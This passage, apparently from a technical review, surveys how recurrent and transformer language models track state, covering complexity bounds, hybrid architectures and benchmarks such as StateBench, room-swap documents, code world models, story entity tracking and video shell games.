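A non-linear recurrent network is more powerful than a linear one, but for finite automata the extra power is unnecessary.

| Design | Change to the old state at each token | Depth of the computation for *T* tokens | Automata that a fixed number of layers can simulate |
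|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | One fixed matrix | Constant | At most the solvable ones, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| Mamba | A separate multiplier for each entry | Constant | At most the solvable ones, if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Partial erasure along one direction | About log *T* | All aperiodic ones and some that count |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Also reflections | About log *T* | All |
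| Non-linear recurrent network | A non-linear function | *T* | All |

Gated DeltaNet needs logarithmic rather than constant depth, so it doesn't refute Merrill and Sabharwal's conjecture that architectures as parallel as the transformer share its limits. But this difference requires little extra computation. Grazzi and colleagues report that allowing negative eigenvalues adds no computation in Mamba or DeltaNet. Negative eigenvalues do conflict with a numerical method used in some diagonal designs, such as Mamba-2. These designs multiply long series of numbers by adding their logarithms, which requires the numbers to be positive.

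Unrestricted matrices take more computation, but a model can keep them small. *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) places a separate recurrence with 4 to 32 state variables beside a transformer. The recurrence takes only the tokens as input, so the model can compute its states for the whole text in a single scan and then pass them to all the layers. With *L* layers, the depth is then about *L* + log *T*, compared with *L* log *T* when every layer has its own recurrence. But the recurrence can't use what the transformer has computed about a sentence. In the river bank example, it would have to update its state before the deeper layers had determined the meaning of "bank".

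Non-linear recurrent networks have an advantage on problems where the state has no finite limit. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that they can solve problems thought to be too hard for any linear recurrent model, but that doing so requires much deeper circuits. Only the non-linear models did well on a test of whether two points in a graph are connected.

*ParaRNN* (2025) claims to have removed the barrier to training non-linear networks in parallel. Such methods treat the states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations and solve it with Newton's method, which starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, object that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a given architecture will need. They add that the method is practical only with diagonal matrices, which prevent the entries of the state from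 mixing. The first objection fits complexity theory, because if a few rounds were always enough, problems that theorists think are inherently sequential would be easy to parallelize.

Mishra and colleagues instead accept the slowdown from sequential computation. Their M²RNN layer has a non-linear update but stores its state as a matrix, as Gated DeltaNet does. They argue that earlier non-linear networks did poorly on language because their states were too small, not because they were non-linear. The layer tracked S3 perfectly on sequences longer than those in training, but S3 is a much easier test than S5 because it is solvable. They found that using M²RNN in just one layer of a model slows training very little.

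### Ordinary language tasks

The new designs have improved language models, but there is only weak evidence that better state tracking is the reason. Olmo Hybrid needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table gives scores after a second training stage on selected data, except for the last row, which comes from a later stage that adapts the models to long texts.

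| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions in science and technology | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| LBPP, a separate set of programming problems | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| RULER, finding information in 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 85.0 |

Code improved least, though we might expect it to improve most if state tracking were behind the gains, since the value of a variable often depends on a series of updates. The gain on long texts is substantial, but part of it comes from using a different method to adapt the model to them. The hybrid scored 76.9 when adapted with the same method as Olmo 3.

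Merrill, Li and colleagues also compared the two architectures at sizes from 60 million to one billion weights and fitted a formula for how a model's error falls with size and data. The coefficient of the data term was about 12% lower for the hybrid. Because error falls slowly as data grows, this reduction has the same effect as training on about 1.8 times as much data, if everything else is equal. They suggest that text contains many small tasks and that a more expressive architecture can learn more of them. This is plausible, but improvements unrelated to state tracking could also lower the coefficient. By the same formula, a model made only of Gated DeltaNet layers needed about 20% more data than the transformer at one billion weights, so recurrence alone doesn't explain the hybrid's advantage.

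M²RNN's gains are also hard to attribute to better state tracking alone. In models with seven billion weights, only some of which are active for each token, hybrids with M²RNN layers had a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers. Adding one M²RNN layer to an existing hybrid also raised scores on LongBench, a test of long texts, by up to 8 points. But these models also differ more generally in how they store and update information in memory.

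In the most direct test, which is older and smaller, Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with 340 million and 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, changing only the range of the eigenvalues. Allowing negative eigenvalues lowered perplexity at both sizes on code and mathematics, where state tracking should help, but raised it slightly on a test of factual recall. The average score on standard benchmarks fell from 46.1 to 45.8 in the smaller model and from 53.1 to 52.4 in the larger one. In Mamba, the same change raised the average score but worsened perplexity on code and mathematics. The researchers suggest that models may need more than 100 billion tokens to benefit fully from the added expressive power.

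## How pretrained and frontier models perform

Researchers test whether a general language model can track state by giving it a state-tracking problem and checking the answer. If the answer is wrong, the model may have misread an update, lost its place in the list, combined two updates incorrectly or run out of room for its working. The circuit bounds concern at most the errors in combining updates.

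### One source, four levels

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced the benchmark StateBench in November 2026. StateBench varies the kind of update and holds most other features of a problem fixed. Each problem starts as a sequence of statements at the swap level, the hardest of four levels. The sequence uses 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables plus a temporary one, and each statement either writes a constant into a variable or copies another variable's value into it, so swapping two variables takes three copies. The generator then rewrites the statements to produce the three easier versions.

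Suppose that *t* is 1, *a* is 3 and *b* is 8, that numbers wrap around at 100, and that the source swaps *a* and *b*:

| Level | Statements | Final *a*, *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | *t* ← *a*; *a* ← *b*; *b* ← *t* | 8, 3 |
| Self-increment | *t* ← *t* + 2; *a* ← *a* + 5; *b* ← *b* + 95 | 8, 3 |
| Overwrite | *t* ← 3; *a* ← 8; *b* ← 3 | 8, 3 |
| Write once | *t* ← 1; *a* ← 3; *b* ← 8 | 3, 8 |

All four versions have the same number of variables, and a given step changes the same variable in each version, so a difference in scores should come from the kind of update. At the write-once level, any statement about a variable gives its final value. At the overwrite level, a model has to find the latest statement about the variable. At the self-increment level, it has to find the latest constant assigned to the variable and add every later increment, but it can ignore the other variables. The variables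 depend on each other only at the swap level.

The problems have between 8 and 64,000 assignments, and the longest take up almost a million tokens. A problem's source contains at most 64 constants, however long it is, so a model can't rely on frequent resets to shorten the task. The longest chain of dependent steps has about 32,000 steps at the swap level and 21,000 at the self-increment level.

Even at the swap level, two of the four problem sizes are not hard in the theoretical sense, because they have fewer than five variables, too few for a non-solvable group. A low score at this level therefore combines results on problems that the conjecture places beyond a fixed-depth transformer with results on problems that it doesn't.

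Every problem comes in six formats: integer code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and "magic numbers" scattered through unrelated prose. The last format is modeled on RULER, the long-text test on which Olmo Hybrid did well. A model can answer by choosing among five final states or by writing the final state.

The benchmark's designers also asked which levels matter for real programs. They measured sensitivity as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result. The median was 0.08 at the two easier levels and about 0.75 at the two harder ones. They also measured it on CruxEval, a set of short Python functions with known inputs and outputs. Most of these functions had either very high or very low sensitivity.

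They conclude that understanding code requires the harder kinds of state tracking. This is plausible, but sensitivity is weak evidence for it. A function that builds a list one item at a time is highly sensitive, because changing any item changes the output, yet each item of the output depends on only one step. The theorem linking sensitivity to counting also describes how sensitivity grows with sequence length, but most of these functions are short.

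### Three groups of models

The first group consists of models with 275 million weights, trained from scratch on StateBench sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. The second consists of open models trained on ordinary text, including Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, with up to seven billion weights. The third consists of four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna.

| Models | Write once | Overwrite | Self-increment | Swap |
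|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained on the task | Fail on longer sequences | Fail on longer sequences | Fail on longer sequences | Not fully learned even at training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet and hybrids trained on the task | Near perfect up to 64,000 assignments | Near perfect up to 64,000 | Near perfect up to 64,000 | Learned at training lengths, partial success beyond |
| Pretrained on text, up to 7 billion weights | Good, except the smallest transformer | About 90% at best, falling with length | Not reliable | Chance at every length |
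| Commercial | Strong | Strong | Fall to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens | Fall to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The results for trained models roughly follow the theory. At the swap level, Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while the version without them lost accuracy as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. Transformers with rotary position encodings, a common kind, also stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length on the easier levels, but those without position encodings began to fail immediately. Sorting the training data from low to high sensitivity helped very little.

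The theory doesn't explain the pretrained models' results at the swap level. Olmo Hybrid has recurrent layers with negative eigenvalues, which can track any finite state, but it scored at chance even on the shortest problems, as did Olmo 3. Much smaller models learned these problems when trained on them, so the larger models' failure must come from what they learned from text and how they process the problem, not their architecture.

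Problem format also had a large effect. Small pretrained models were nearly perfect on write-once problems in the RULER format but near chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet instructions, so a test with only one format could have made the same model look competent or incapable. The overall results use each model's best format, which favors the models.

The commercial models had to write out the final state instead of choosing from five options, so guessing would score close to zero. The texts are of similar length at all four levels, so length is unlikely to explain the sharp difference between the two easier and the two harder levels. This difference can't confirm the circuit bound, because the models can reason in text before they answer, and the limit on a single pass then no longer applies. They also failed at the self-increment level, where the bound doesn't predict failure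 even for a single pass. The paper doesn't state how much reasoning or output the models were allowed, although those limits affect performance.

### A thousand room swaps

Lee's study, also from November 2026, tested commercial and open models on a simpler document, a list of room swaps like the one in the opening example, with up to 1,000 numbered lines. The model has to give every person's room at the end.

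Lee first compared answers with and without written intermediate steps, using short sequences of S5 permutations. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 3 of 100 two-event cases without the steps and 96 with them. When it could write out the steps, it also solved 99 of 100 four-event cases and made no errors with 8, 16 or 32 events. It gave the right final state in 24 of 25 cases with 64 events, but with 256 it got every intermediate state right in one of four cases. It wrote about 230 to 250 tokens per event at the middle lengths.

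The improvement from 3 to 96 shows that the model could interpret the updates and combine two of them. An asymptotic bound can't explain a failure at two events. The model more likely failed because it hadn't learned in training to combine two permutations without writing anything out.

Ten models reasoned without tools about the five longest room-swap documents, which have 1,000 swaps each. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, and Grok 4.7 solved one. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B solved none. One document ends with everyone back where they started, so a model that always answers "nobody moved" would also score one out of five.

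The successful models used many reasoning tokens. Sonnet's median was 3,092 for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or roughly 30 per swap at every length. We would expect this pattern from a model that works through the lines one at a time, and it fits the theorem that a chain of thought proportional to the input's length is enough. Nemotron reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every long document without giving an answer, so its score of zero may partly reflect that limit.

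Five documents are a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 55% would solve all five about one time in 20. Lee also wrote the study at Attractor Dynamics, a company that withholds the trained components and grants no patent licence, so the company has a commercial interest in the proposed method.

### Reading the events, composing them elsewhere

In that method, a language model reads the document in blocks of 50 lines and lists the pair of people in each swap. An ordinary program, which Lee calls a register, then applies the swaps in order. It finds each new arrangement in a lookup table, so the language model never has to combine two events.

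Lee tested seven models this way at 100, 300 and 1,000 swaps, without asking for a chain of thought. All seven solved all five documents at every length. They included Luna, Terra, Qwen and Nemotron, none of which had solved a 1,000-swap document by reasoning alone. For Sonnet, the median time per long document fell from 136 seconds to 10, and the average cost fell by 55%.

Smaller models did worse. Two with four billion weights solved all the documents at the two shorter lengths but only three of five at 1,000 swaps, and an unnamed small commercial model solved at most one. The register applies a swap even if the model misread it, so even rare reading errors matter. One of the four-billion-weight models misread only 2 of 5,000 swaps. At that rate, the chance of reading 1,000 swaps without an error is about 67%.

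For models whose activations are accessible, Lee trained a small classifier to read each event directly from a middle layer. With a model of only 0.8 billion weights, the classifier read every event correctly in all 299 inputs, each with 43,687 events. In a repeat on another machine, it misread one event across 299 inputs, which was enough to miss the study's reliability target. That event was number 278 in its input, and the register held the wrong state from there to the end. A larger follow-up had one failure in 473 inputs.

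The experiment shows that reading these documents accounts for little of the task's difficulty. A regular expression, a simple text-search pattern, could also extract the swaps, and with the register it solved all 15 documents in well under a millisecond each. Extraction is much harder in natural prose. On 500 comments from software projects, a model trained to identify the recorded change was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a method that guessed from past frequencies. On questions about long chat histories, adding the register lowered GPT-6.1 Terra's accuracy from 94.7% to 86.0%.

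### Losing the place in a program

Developers train code world models to simulate a program by writing out each line as it runs, followed by the values of all variables. The model therefore only has to update the state one step at a time, as in a chain of thought that lists every state. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) examined the errors of one such model, CWM.

CWM predicted the right output for 85.0% of 800 samples from CruxEval and 91.4% of 723 samples from HumanEval, another set of Python problems. On CruxEval, programs that output text strings made up 46% of the samples but 73% of the wrong predictions.

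Rahmani then tested nested functions, where the output of one becomes the input of the next. CWM made no errors in 70 samples with five nested functions on non-string data such as numbers and lists. With string functions, its accuracy fell from 75% for two nested functions to 25% for five. CWM had applied the same string functions correctly 95.3% of the time on their own, so if its errors were independent, its accuracy with five would have been about 79%.

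The likely cause is how models divide text into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token on their own, but inside "a-.-.b" they are split between other tokens, so a model that has to split the string at "-." may not find the separator, even though it is easy to see in the characters. Neither function composition nor the number of layers was the obstacle here.

To test longer sequences, Rahmani used programs that rearrange five variables between 8 and 128 times, which is the S5 word problem in code. According to Rahmani's blog post of the same title (2026), CWM's accuracy fell to zero at 64 or more rearrangements. The model usually updated the variables correctly, but at some point it copied the wrong next line from the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the right line at each step, the model's accuracy was 90% at 128 steps.

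The paper and the post describe this second test differently. In the paper, Rahmani supplies only the lines, and the model continues from its own states. A final accuracy of 90% would then mean that about 99.9% of individual updates were right. The post says the test also inserted the correct state after every line. If so, the result measures single updates and doesn't show that the model can keep the state right for 128 steps. Either way, failure to find the next line was the main source of errors in the original test.

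Retrieving the right event was also the hard part of Merrill and Sabharwal's chain-of-thought construction. Lines that rearrange the same five variables look very similar, so a model is even more likely to copy the wrong one.

### Why the two November studies differ

Claude Opus 5.5 solved all five room-swap documents, but the commercial models in the StateBench paper, including Opus 5.5, fell to chance accuracy on long problems at the two harder levels. Lee also tested models on StateBench problems, using the benchmark's own prompt and a limit of 16,384 output tokens. Each row of the table covers 30 problems, with length given in tokens. For the fourth column, the limit was four times as high and the models used a high reasoning setting.

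| Model and problems | Right | Cut off by the limit | Right with more room and effort | Right with extraction and a register | Right with a program the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, self-increment, 32,000 | 17 | 13 | Not tested | 29 | 30 |
| Opus 5.5, swap, 32,000 | 4 | 24 | Not tested | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, self-increment, 32,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swap, 32,000 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 27 |
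| GPT-6 Luna, self-increment, 16,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, swap, 16,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 29 | 24 |

For Opus, the token limit explains most of the difference. At the self-increment level, it correctly answered all 17 problems it finished and got the 13 it didn't finish wrong. In the room-swap test, it used 24,906 reasoning tokens on documents with 1,000 swaps, so it would probably have failed there too under a limit of 16,384. At the swap level, only six of its replies finished within the limit, and three of those were right, which is too few to show how well Opus tracks swaps when it has enough tokens.

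The limit doesn't explain the results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which usually finished well within it and gave a wrong answer. Raising both the limit and the effort barely helped. The two studies agree on Luna, which also failed on all the 1,000-swap documents. Sol's results aren't directly comparable because the room-swap study used the later versions 6.1 and 6.2.

The tasks also differ. Each line of the room-swap document describes a whole swap, while StateBench uses three statements and a temporary variable. The room-swap task involves five people, while StateBench has up to 16 variables. At StateBench's typical 15 to 25 tokens per statement, 32,000 tokens hold somewhere between 1,250 and 2,200 statements. The room-swap lines are numbered, so a model that has just processed line 417 can look for line 418. StateBench's statements have no numbers, and some formats mix them with filler. CWM's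 errors suggest that numbering could matter a great deal, but neither study tested this. Giving the same models StateBench problems with numbered lines would be a simple test.

The last two columns also show that the models could extract the information they needed. When Sol wrote and ran a program to process the statements, it solved 25 and 27 of the 30 problems. Its failures without a program therefore occurred while it was working through the list, but the table doesn't show where in that process.

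### Moving objects in stories

Most stories require much simpler state tracking. Kim and Schuster's 2023 box task became the template for testing it, and Tang and colleagues later used the same task for their probes. Models trained almost entirely on ordinary text failed the task, even with 175 billion weights. GPT-3.5, which had also been trained on code, was the first to show some success. A 2024 follow-up found reliable tracking in open models with 13 billion weights and extensive extra training on code.

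*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) argues that the box task was harder than necessary because it reads like a program. The paper uses stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key in a basket, where she finds a photo. She moves the key to a box, then the photo to a bag. The question is where the key ends up. The simplest stories have one object in one place, and the hardest have four objects in four places.

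They also tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story. When participants had to name the place themselves, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on those with three objects. When they could choose between two continuations, it fell from 89% to 76%. Accuracy depended on how many things they had to track, not on how recently the story had mentioned the object.

Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities each model gave to a right and a wrong continuation, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% with 70 million weights to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Two models with about 70 billion weights were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty. Replacing the objects with made-up words or implausible objects changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models weren't relying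 on which objects usually belong in which places.

These results show that models can follow simple changes of location without code-like prompts or written reasoning, but not that they compose updates. Each move in the stories includes the object's name and destination, so the answer is always the latest place linked to that object. In StateBench's terms, this is at most an overwrite problem. The made-up words rule out one shortcut, but models can still answer by finding the latest place. The comparison with people is less striking than the title suggests, since the people had a time limit and couldn't reread the story once the question appeared, while the models could attend to every word.

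Tang and colleagues traced a lookup of this kind in CodeLlama-13B. Some attention heads find the phrase where an object is put into the box in question and pass on the phrase's position. Heads in later layers use that position to fetch the object's name. The model uses a similar mechanism for objects in the initial list of contents and objects added by a later instruction.

Language models can appear to track state when they are only looking up an earlier result. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) tested older, small models on randomly generated automata. They gave the models a list of moves with the result of every move except the last, which the models had to predict. Accuracy generally improved as the list grew longer, although a longer sequence should make state tracking harder. A longer list is more likely to contain the final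 move already, so a model can copy the earlier result. Their analysis of the models' attention also pointed to pattern matching.

### The shell game

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles the cups. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) tested models that accept video on 100 short clips of this game and a similar one with cards. Each clip had three objects and five swaps. Every model scored close to one in three, the same as guessing. Gemini 3 Pro, the best-known of them, scored 34%.

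Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on shell-game clips in an earlier video benchmark, but many of those clips showed transparent or distinguishable cups, or no swaps. On the 65 clips without such clues, it scored 31%. The 80% is therefore weak evidence that it could follow a hidden ball.

Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects in a video is NC1-complete, and they present this as an explanation of why models need intermediate steps, but the theorem doesn't explain their experimental results. Their clips have three objects, whose rearrangements form a solvable group, and accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. The models also failed with two cups, where the task reduces to parity. Several wrote out logically consistent intermediate steps, but these described swaps that hadn't happened or named the wrong cups.

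The errors came mainly from perception. In another benchmark, arrows in the video mark each swap, so a model can read the updates from single frames. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, solved 56% of those problems. The models in Liu and Lee's test also date from early 2026 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

Liu and Lee then got one open model, Molmo2, to play the game well. Its developers had already trained it to follow objects in video and write down their coordinates every half second, but when asked where the ball was, it answered immediately and did no better than chance. Liu and Lee fine-tuned it on 300 text-only examples that gave an object's coordinates over time, followed by the answer. The model then wrote out the object's path before answering, and its accuracy rose to 91%. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the written path jumped from one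 identical object to another.
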